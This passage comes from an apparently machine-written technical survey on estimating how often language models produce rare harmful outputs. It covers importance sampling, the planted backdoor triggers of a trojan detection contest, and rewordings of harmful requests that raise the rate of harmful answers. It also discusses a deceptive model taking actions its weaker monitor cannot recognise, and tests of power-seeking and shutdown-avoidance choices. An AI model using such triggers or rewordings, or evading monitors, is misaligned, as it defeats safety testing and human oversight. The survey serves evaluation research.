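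This is under-coverage, and an unsuitable search objective can easily cause it. Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in the surrogate that guides their training method. A surrogate that also favors harmless completions only wastes samples, but one that leaves out part of the event can produce the pattern in the table. For example, if the event is an AI agent destroying important data, a surrogate that rewards delete commands will lead the search to many deletions, but the search may miss cases where the agent overwrites the files instead.

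### Improbable finds and inputs left out of the search

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate risks by extrapolating from ordinary queries. They argue that optimization, the natural alternative, produces both false positives and false negatives.

The false positives are cases too rare to come up in practice. A search that can change any token may end with a string like the 30 random tokens described earlier, which had a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰. A service that receives a billion queries a day would receive about 4 × 10¹³ in a century, so it would never see this string by chance. (An attacker who knows the string can of course send it deliberately.)

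Importance weights deal with this problem if the tester can calculate them, but they are only as realistic as the input distribution. Straznickas and colleagues tried adding a penalty for improbable text to their search. One resulting prompt had a perplexity of about 180, meaning that the model gave its tokens an average probability of about 1 in 180, but it still read mostly as gibberish. They found that such prompts generally look less fluent than ordinary text with the same perplexity. If a language model serves as the input distribution, a search that favors probable text may therefore find strings to which the model assigns a far higher probability than they would have among real users' inputs. Scoring these strings with a second language model could expose some of them.

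According to Jones and colleagues, false negatives can occur because the optimizer stops before it reaches the best solution or because it searches the wrong attack surface, which is the set of things an attacker or user can vary. A search over single prompts cannot find a failure that needs a long conversation. A search that uses argmax decoding misses failures that occur only in some sampled answers, which were the large majority of failures in the experiment with 313 harmful requests. Straznickas and colleagues similarly argue that attacks in which a language model writes the prompts cover a smaller set of prompts than gradient-based searches can reach.

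Weights cannot correct for inputs that the search never tries. Extrapolating from ordinary queries avoids this problem but requires the test queries to resemble those the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts also rest on assumptions and suggest weighing the two methods' assumptions against each other.

### Planted triggers in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

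To find out what a search has missed, someone has to know which inputs trigger the rare outputs. The organizers of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 knew because they had planted trojans, or backdoors, which are hidden behaviors trained into a model and set off by particular inputs. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the smaller of the contest's two trojan models, a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia.

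The organizers trained the model to produce 100 harmful target texts, mostly computer commands, each in response to any of ten different triggers. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." Participants received the model's weights, all 100 target texts and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80.

Two scores from 0 to 1 measured success, both using BLEU, a measure of overlapping words and phrases. One compared the model's argmax-decoded output for each submitted trigger with the target text. The other, recall, compared each planted trigger with the most similar submitted one.

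| Search method | Producing the target text | Recall of planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| UAT | 0.03 | 0.131 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The winning team, Straznickas and colleagues, submitted 20 triggers for each target text, or 1,600 in total, and nearly all of them made the model produce the target. However, they report that nobody identified the planted triggers. The team's recall was still 0.167, but random sentences similar to the known triggers score between 0.14 and 0.17 because they share some words with the planted ones by chance.

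The two rows for Greedy Coordinate Gradient show that a failed search may prove little. The public code scored 0.068, and a tester using it might have concluded that the model was fairly safe. Straznickas and colleagues raised the score to 0.987 with the same algorithm, model and target texts. They changed the objective to concentrate on the least likely token of the target text and adjusted the settings, which reduced the average time per text from 120 seconds to 17. They also started many searches from triggers that already worked for other target texts, which sometimes led to a new trigger in one to three steps.

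More searching would probably not have recovered most of the planted triggers, because other strings scored higher on the search objective. Straznickas and colleagues started their search at triggers they already knew. In the final version of the model, the search stayed at only about 33% of these triggers. From the rest, it moved to a different string that made the target text more likely. In an earlier practice model, it stayed at only 5.5%.

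A search that finds unplanted triggers but misses the planted ones could make a probability estimate far too low. The contest didn't reward natural text, so suppose a search finds a trigger of 12 unrelated tokens, each with a probability of 10⁻⁴ in ordinary writing. The whole string has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁸. A planted 12-token sentence with an average probability of 1/50 per token has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is 4 × 10²⁷ times higher. An estimate based only on the triggers the search found could then miss nearly all of the probability. But the unplanted triggers might be numerous enough to outweigh the planted ones. The contest didn't measure this, since nobody had to estimate a probability.

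The task was easier than a real audit in some respects, because an auditor would usually not know the exact harmful outputs or any of the triggers, and might not have the original model for comparison. But the organizers had trained the models to resist standard searches, and identifying the exact triggers is probably much harder than detecting that someone has tampered with a model. Maloyan and colleagues also mention that trojans could be provably undiscoverable under cryptographic assumptions, which would resemble the hash example. At the time, researchers had shown this only for toy models.

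These are old results on a small model, and later work has added more interpretation than evidence. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reports the same gap from the same contest data. Maloyan attributes the gap to the enormous number of possible triggers and suggests that it will grow with model size. The explanation seems incomplete, because the search often moved away from a planted trigger even when it started there. The prediction about model size is untested, and these two scores could hardly confirm it. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, one score is already close to its maximum and the other is no better than chance, so the gap has almost no room to grow.

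### Effective sample size

The standard warning sign of a poor proposal distribution is a low effective sample size. For the weights w of all the hits in a run, it is

ESS = (Σ wⱼ)² / Σ wⱼ².

If k hits have equal weights, the effective sample size is k. If one hit's weight is much larger than all the others together, the effective sample size is close to 1, because the estimate depends almost entirely on that hit. Yang and colleagues divide the effective sample size by the number of hits to get a ratio between 0 and 1.

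In the two-route example, a run that never hits A has about 5,000 hits with equal weights, so its effective sample size is about 5,000 and its ratio is 1, the best possible value. With unlimited samples, the ratio would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. A single hit on A lowers the effective sample size to 1.002. The check is therefore completely misleading in 99% of runs, and it shows a problem only after the search has found A.

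A related check averages the weights of all the samples, including those in which the event doesn't occur. The average should be 1. In the example it is, to within about 1%, but the missing route would change it by less than one part in a million, so the check can't detect that the route is missing.

Yang and colleagues warn that the observed ratio can stay high even when routes without a hit make the true unevenness arbitrarily large. They use the ratio only as rough feedback during training. An estimate can miss most of the probability even when its effective sample size is high, though a low effective sample size is good evidence that the estimate is unreliable.

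### Independent restarts and different proposals

Repeating the estimate can help, but the tester needs to restart the search itself from different random starting points, so that it has a new chance to find another route. If the tester only drew ten new sets of 10,000 samples from the same proposal distribution, there would be a 90% chance that all ten missed route A, and the ten estimates would agree to within a few percent.

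Even then, some routes may be much easier to find than others. If each new search has a 50% chance of settling on route B, all ten searches will do so about once in 1,000 times. If the chance is 90%, all ten will settle on B 35% of the time. Agreement between restarts therefore shows that the search is consistent, but not that it has found every route.

When two searches disagree, the tester should pool their samples rather than average their estimates, and calculate each weight as if every sample came from an equal mixture of the two proposal distributions. Suppose that a second search draws route A half the time and B once in a million samples. It will usually give an estimate of 9 × 10⁻⁷, and averaging this with the first estimate gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value. The mixture draws each route a quarter of the time, so hits on A have a weight of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ and hits on B have a weight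 of 4 × 10⁻⁷. With 10,000 pooled samples, the estimate is 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of about 1.5%.

Using a different search method can reveal more than restarting the same one. Wu and Hilton note that training a model to resist the inputs found by one search method generally gives little protection against other methods, which suggests that different methods often find different inputs. But methods with the same objective can miss the same inputs. In the trojan contest, the search methods differed in many details but all looked for inputs that make the target text likely, and none recovered the planted triggers. To add much information, a second method should differ in its objective or in the set of inputs it searches.

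### Events with known probabilities

A tester can also run the method on events whose probabilities are known from another source, such as the single-token events for which Yang and colleagues calculated precise reference probabilities. This is the most direct test of accuracy, and unlike the effective sample size, it can reveal that the search has missed a way of producing the output. But the result may not carry over to other events, such as harmful answers.

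A tester who plants a trigger to create a more realistic test event would still need a count or some other reference for the event's total probability. In the trojan contest, training the model to respond to one sentence also made it respond to many other strings, so the probability of the planted sentence is only a lower limit on the probability of the event.

The choice of error measure matters too. A common one is the relative mean squared error, the average of (p̂/p − 1)² over repeated estimates. In the two-route example its true value is 81, nearly all of it from the rare overestimates. A tester who ran 100 estimates would have a 37% chance of never hitting A, and would then measure 0.81. Yang and colleagues give this instability as a reason to report the error that 95% of estimates stay within. In the two-route example that error is about a factor of ten, which is accurate for a typical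 run but leaves out the 1% of runs with estimates 90 times too high.

### Comparison with plain counting

Naive sampling is not biased toward any route, so its hits are a fair sample of the ways the event happens. In the two-route example, three million ordinary runs would produce three hits on average, compared with 0.3 if the estimate of 10⁻⁷ were right. The chance of at least two hits is 80%, compared with only 3.7% under the low estimate. The hits would most likely come from route A, so the tester could also use them to improve the search.

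For rarer events, this many runs is not enough, so testers usually compare the methods on a more common version of the event, for example by lowering the threshold of a score or choosing a more frequent token. This comparison is weaker because the important routes can change as the event becomes rarer.

Suppose one route has a probability of 10⁻⁴ at a low threshold and 10⁻⁹ at a high one, while a second route has a probability of 10⁻⁷ at both. If a method misses the second route, its estimate is 0.1% too low at the low threshold, and no practical comparison would reveal the error. At the high threshold, its estimate is about 100 times too low. Comparing the methods at several thresholds can show whether the error is growing, but it cannot rule out a route that becomes important only beyond the last comparison.

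### Comparison with an estimator that needs no search

Activation extrapolation doesn't depend on a search, so it could in principle reveal a route that the search missed. In practice a disagreement between the two estimates is hard to interpret, because QLD's estimates were mostly too high when Parulekar and Liu tested it. If QLD gives 10⁻⁵ and the search gives 10⁻⁷, the search may have missed a route, or QLD's assumption of independence may be wrong. A high estimate from GA-AMLS is just as ambiguous, because its prior may be wrong.

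The two approaches also do not fail independently. If a trigger has no effect until it is complete, the search has no signal to follow towards it, and the trigger may also leave no trace in the activations on ordinary inputs. Low probability estimates from both approaches are therefore some evidence against a route to the output that builds up gradually, but hardly any against an all-or-nothing trigger.

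### A lower limit and an upper limit

An importance sampling estimate can give a lower bound on p even when the search is incomplete. By Markov's inequality, an estimate that is never negative is 20 or more times its average in at most 5% of runs. The average of an unbiased estimate is p, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at least p̂/20. This bound still holds if the proposal distribution leaves out some routes to the output, since that only lowers the average. The bound requires exact weights, which ITGIS and Iterative Unalignment have and MHIS lacks. It also requires that the tester not pick the highest of several estimates.

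The search gives no matching upper limit, because a route it missed can have any probability. An upper limit has to come from ordinary runs or an assumption about the model. In the two-route example, a typical run of the search gives a lower limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹. If the tester also makes 10,000 ordinary runs and sees no hits, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The true value of 10⁻⁶ lies between these limits, which differ by a factor of 60,000. The search alone gives an estimate of 10⁻⁷ with a reported error of 1%.

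## What an estimate says about risk in use

An estimate of 10⁻⁶ is a probability for a single run, but a decision about releasing a model depends on the risk over all its runs. Converting one to the other is simple arithmetic if the runs are independent. Most of the difficulty lies in the judge that recognizes the target event and the distribution of prompts, both of which are taken as given in the estimate.

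### From one run to a million

If an event has probability p = 10⁻⁶ per run, n = 1,000,000 runs give np = 1 expected event. The chance of at least one event is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 63%, which leaves a 37% chance of none. A footnote by Angell and colleagues approximates the chance of at least one event by np, which would give 100% here. The approximation is good only when np is well below 1.

| Expected events | Chance of at least one |
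|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

This calculation should account for uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose a tester thinks p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷. The chance of at least one event in a million runs is the average of the chances for the two values, which is 55%. Using the average p in the formula would wrongly give 99%, because that average is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, or about five expected events in a million runs.

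Dependence between runs changes the chance of seeing at least one event, but not the expected number. Suppose one prompt in a million triggers the event under argmax decoding, and an automated system sends 1,000 different prompts 1,000 times each. The expected number of events in those million runs is still one, but there is only about a 0.1% chance that any of the prompts is a trigger, and if one is, the event happens 1,000 times. Users who resend a refused request until it works may make independent attempts, but they add runs on the prompts most likely to produce the event, so the average p from the test no longer applies.

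### When the judge is wrong more often than the model

Let s be the share of real events that the judge recognizes, and f the share of other outputs that it wrongly flags. A tester who counts hits then measures

measured rate = s · p + f · (1 − p).

With p = 10⁻⁶, s = 1 and f = 10⁻⁴, the measured rate is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, which is 101 times the true probability. About 99% of the hits are false. A model that never produced the event would have almost the same measured rate, 1.00 × 10⁻⁴.

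Subtracting f would require knowing it very precisely. Measuring f to within 1% takes about 10⁸ human-checked harmless outputs, and the remaining uncertainty is still 10⁻⁶, as large as p itself. Adding a second judge helps more if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, since both would then flag a harmless output only once in 10⁸ runs. But two language models may well misjudge the same answers.

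Importance sampling leaves the average error from the judge's false alarms unchanged but concentrates it in a few runs. Suppose that an altered model produces the event in half of its 1,000 samples, with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for each real event and about 2 for each harmless answer. There is a 95% chance that the judge flags none of the 500 harmless answers, and the estimate is then the correct 10⁻⁶. In most of the other runs it flags exactly one, which adds 2/1,000 and makes the estimate about 2,000 times too high. The average over many runs is again 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

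This pattern makes false alarms easier to catch. In the bad runs, one hit accounts for 99.95% of the estimate, so a tester who reads the hits in descending order of weight will find the mistake first. With naive sampling, the tester would have to read about 101 hits for each real one. If the weight is spread over many hits, the tester can review a random sample, choosing hits with probability proportional to weight, and multiply the estimate by the share that are real to correct it. If 60 hits chosen this way are all real, the rule of three implies that false alarms make up at most about 5% of the estimate.

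To find events that the judge missed, the tester has to read some of the outputs that the judge did not flag, as well as the hits. Samples from the altered model are useful for this because they contain many more real events. A judge that misses a random half of all events only halves the estimate, which hardly matters when the other errors are factors of ten, but missing an entire kind of event is worse.

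Mark Xu discussed this problem for very capable models in the Alignment Research Center's 2024 essay on tail risk. He imagines a weaker, trusted model checking the actions a stronger one proposes. If the weaker model has even a small chance of recognizing each catastrophic action, the estimated probability of catastrophe may be inaccurate but can still separate a deceptive model from a harmless one. But if it can never recognize some of these actions, and the stronger model knows which ones, a deceptive model could take them and still have an estimated probability of zero. Reading a sample of outputs might not help, since a person may not recognize these actions either.

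### The same request in other words

Rewording a prompt can greatly change the estimate for it. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the target model. (Grok-3 refused to reword four others, which concerned biosecurity.) They used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each version. The results for one request, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, were as follows.

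| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

For Phi-4, the reworded request asks how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread". That small change raises the estimated probability by a factor of about 200,000.

The highest of 25 noisy estimates will tend to be too high, so part of such a gap could come from selecting the highest one. To check, Angell and colleagues took 100 requests and sampled 100 ordinary answers to each original and 100 to its worst rewording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These new samples don't share the errors of the original estimates, so the large shifts are real for many requests.

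The rewordings may not all be equivalent to the original requests. In one published example, a request for a letter threatening somebody's family becomes a request for a "hostile note". In another, a plan to beat up a neighbor becomes a plan to "physically confront" him. Milder wording could account for some of the increase. This hardly matters to a tester, since real users also vary in how mildly they phrase the same request.

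An estimate for one wording of a request is a poor guide to the risk from the request as a whole. If users chose equally among the 26 versions of the xenophobia request, the average probability for Phi-4 would be at least 0.19/26, or about 0.7%, even if the other 25 never produced a harmful answer. This is nearly 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. The average depends mostly on the worst few wordings, and a tester who tries only one wording will usually miss them.

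### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones and colleagues try to predict how bad the worst wording will be among many more queries than a tester can try. They call the probability that a query produces the target behavior its elicitation probability, which is the same fixed-prompt probability that Angell and colleagues estimate. Their forecast works as follows:

1. Draw m test queries from the distribution expected in use, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
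2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). This gives −2.6 for a probability of 10⁻⁶, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate S, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. For n queries in use, find the score that a share of 1/n should exceed, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability. (The paper prints a minus sign before b in this formula, but the plus sign follows from the line above it.)

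The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem states that, under fairly general conditions, the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distributions. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding x is

1 − exp( −e^(−(x − μ)/β) ) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β) for large x,

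where μ and β set its location and spread. The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in x.

Jones and colleagues argue by analogy that these scores belong to the Gumbel family, because the theorem doesn't show which of the three families they belong to. When developers train a model for longer, the logarithm of its average loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of training. Taking the best of more queries is also a kind of optimization, so the logarithm of −ln p might fall in the same way. The analogy is a reason to try the formula, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

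Suppose a tester tries 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. For simplicity, we draw the line through just these two points.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability exceeded by one query in that many |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by 2/3, where p is the highest failure probability among the queries. All 1,000 test queries have a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, but the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that fails about once in 60 attempts. The forecast is sensitive to the measured values. If the highest test probability were 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the highest forecast probability for 100,000 queries would be 0.3%.

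Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, which equals 1 minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. The aggregate risk can be high even if the model is unlikely to fail on any single query.

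### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test concerned instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries about each one. Jones and colleagues measured how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to give one particular harmful sentence, or an important keyword within it. They could calculate each probability in a single pass through the model, without sampling. They then used the results from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast those for 10,000 or more.

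In a second test, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The model answered two-choice questions in which one choice was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The baseline for both tests fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten. The table shows each method's average error in orders of magnitude.

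| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances, behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous substances, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line is clearly better than the baseline, but its errors are uneven. For dangerous substances, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk fell within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000 was more reliable, with 86% within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

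The tiny errors for misaligned choices are less impressive than they look, because many of these probabilities are already high in the test set and cannot rise above 1. When no test prompt had made the model more than 50% likely to choose the misaligned answer, the line's average error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline.

Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled whole answers and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. For up to 10,000 queries, their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.47 when they assumed that the worst query in use would be no worse than the worst in the test. The forecasts predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the larger set. But a keyword can appear in a harmless answer,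 so this check is still a crude measure of harm.

### What the forecast assumes

The forecast assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption fails if an attacker adapts to the model's refusals or if users put the model to a new purpose. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test queries from past use or a small beta test, which helps only as long as later queries resemble the earlier ones.

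The extrapolation also assumes that the ten highest scores already follow the trend of the extreme tail. Suppose that one query in 20,000 contains a trigger that always produces the behavior. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no such query, in which case the line through the highest scores would not reflect the trigger. Yet 90,000 queries in use would have a 99% chance of including at least one.

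The largest tests extrapolated by about three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast requires measuring the larger set. Jones and colleagues expect that reaching billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. This seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice as far as anything they tested. In a related experiment, their forecasts were also too high, and the error grew with the distance. They give no uncertainty intervals, which are especially important when a forecast is based on ten points.

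### Better estimates for each query

Most of the tests by Jones and colleagues measure the probability of one exact sentence, so they miss every other way of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues propose to replace this proxy with their importance sampling estimates, in which a judge decides whether the whole answer is harmful. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

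1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if one test query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 5,000 new queries will. Angell and colleagues tested this on their 7,725 rewordings. They estimated F from a random 30% and used it to predict the worst case among the remaining 70%. The predictions closely matched the results at different thresholds.

This is a fairly easy test, because the new queries were mostly new wordings of old requests. Each request had 25 rewordings, so the chance that all of them landed in the larger set is about one in 7,000. A test that kept all the versions of a request in the same set would show whether the method can predict the risk from new requests.

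Angell and colleagues also used the observed shares directly, without fitting a line to the tail. If no test query exceeds the threshold, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. Combining their estimates with the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues would avoid this. Angell and colleagues suggest the combination but did not test it. Errors in the estimates would carry over into the combined forecast. For example, a single false alarm with a large weight could put a harmless query among the ten highest scores and change the slope of the line.

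Another possibility is to change the model so that its worst case is easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning in which a program splits the training tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that simulates deployment. A more predictable tail would make the forecast more useful, but the model could still fail too often.

### A distribution wide enough to include any input

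All these forecasts fail if the model behaves differently on inputs unlike those in the test. To address this, the Alignment Research Center proposes an input distribution "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to any input the model could receive in use. If a deceptive model would act catastrophically on one of those inputs, the probability of catastrophic behavior under this distribution is above zero. A sufficiently good estimator could detect this even if nobody found the input.

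Suppose the wide distribution gives every prompt at least c times its probability in actual use. If the failure probability under the wide distribution is p, the failure probability in use is at most p/c. For example, if c is one in a thousand and p is below 10⁻⁹, the failure probability in use is below 10⁻⁶.

For very wide distributions, c is far too small for this to work. Xu notes that the uniform distribution is certain to include any catastrophic inputs that exist. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, the uniform distribution gives each 30-token prompt a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹. If one such prompt makes up a billionth of real use, c is at most 3 × 10⁻¹³². A tester would then have to show that p is below 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸ to limit the failure rate in use to 10⁻⁶.

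Nearly all the prompts in such a distribution are gibberish, so an estimate above zero may reflect failures on inputs that nobody will ever send. The judge may also misclassify strange outputs. Xu responds to the first problem by arguing that catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to take by accident. A deceptive model would take them deliberately, and therefore far more often than a harmless one, so a rough estimate might be enough to tell the two apart. He concedes that this fails if the judge's false alarms are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes. The argument is also less convincing for simpler failures, such as an insult or a dangerous recipe, which a harmless model might well produce in response to gibberish.

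The estimate also depends heavily on how the tester widens the distribution. In Hilton's example, a model misbehaves when it detects that the year is 2032. If a program inserts a random year from 2000 to 2099 into each test prompt, the model fails on 1% of them. If the program chooses from the years 1 to 9999, the share falls to about one in 10,000. In 2032, the model would fail on almost every prompt. The first two probabilities are correct for their distributions, but neither predicts how often the model will fail in use. A tester can still use them to show that a problem exists or to compare two models on the same distribution.

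Xu suggests two less extreme ways to widen the distribution. One is to add noise to the training inputs. The other is to treat a red team as a distribution over prompts, since its procedure turns random choices into prompts, and to estimate the probability that one attempt succeeds. This probability is easier to interpret. If it is 10⁻⁹ and the team makes 10,000 attempts a day, the team should expect one success in about 270 years.

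Neither approach covers an input that the testers cannot produce. Xu gives the example of a model that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve. He hopes that estimators will eventually use all the information the model has about its future inputs, but he describes no working method. The center has since turned to the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling. *ARC progress update* (Eric, 2025) describes this goal as more directly tied to useful applications.

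OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how often behaviors occur on a narrower distribution of prompts, chosen to resemble those in real use. This makes its results easier to interpret as frequencies, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the method loses resolution when events are rare enough.

### What to report with the number

A reader can interpret an estimate only if the tester also reports the choices behind it:

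- The target event, including the judge, its threshold and its measured error rates.
- The input distribution or the exact prompt, along with the system prompt, decoding method, temperature and maximum length of an answer.
- The estimation method, the number of runs, and whether the tester chose any settings after seeing the results.
- The interval, and whether it covers anything beyond random variation.
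- The checks, such as independent restarts, comparisons with plain counting and a human review of the hits that carry the most weight, including any checks that failed.
- Whether the number is an estimate, a lower limit or an upper limit.

Finding no failures in 100,000 runs supports an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁵ on the failure probability, and reporting it as an estimate of zero would overstate the result. An importance sampling result of 10⁻⁹ supports only a lower limit, so presenting it as "at most one in a billion" would reverse its meaning.

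Certifying that a model is safe would require an upper limit on its probability of failure that holds for the prompts it will actually receive. Plain counting can provide an upper limit, but only for the distribution it samples from and the events its judge detects. A limit of 10⁻⁹ also takes three billion independent runs without a failure. Searches give no upper limit, and the extrapolation methods give one only if their assumptions about unseen behavior are true.

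Better algorithms cannot remove this limitation entirely. Xu points out that accurate estimation is at least NP-hard in general, and computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient general solution. For example, a network can act catastrophically exactly when its input solves a particular logical puzzle. Deciding whether its failure probability is zero then means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. He still hopes estimates can be good enough to detect a model that deliberately causes harm, because training must have produced that tendency and an estimator could use the same information that training used.
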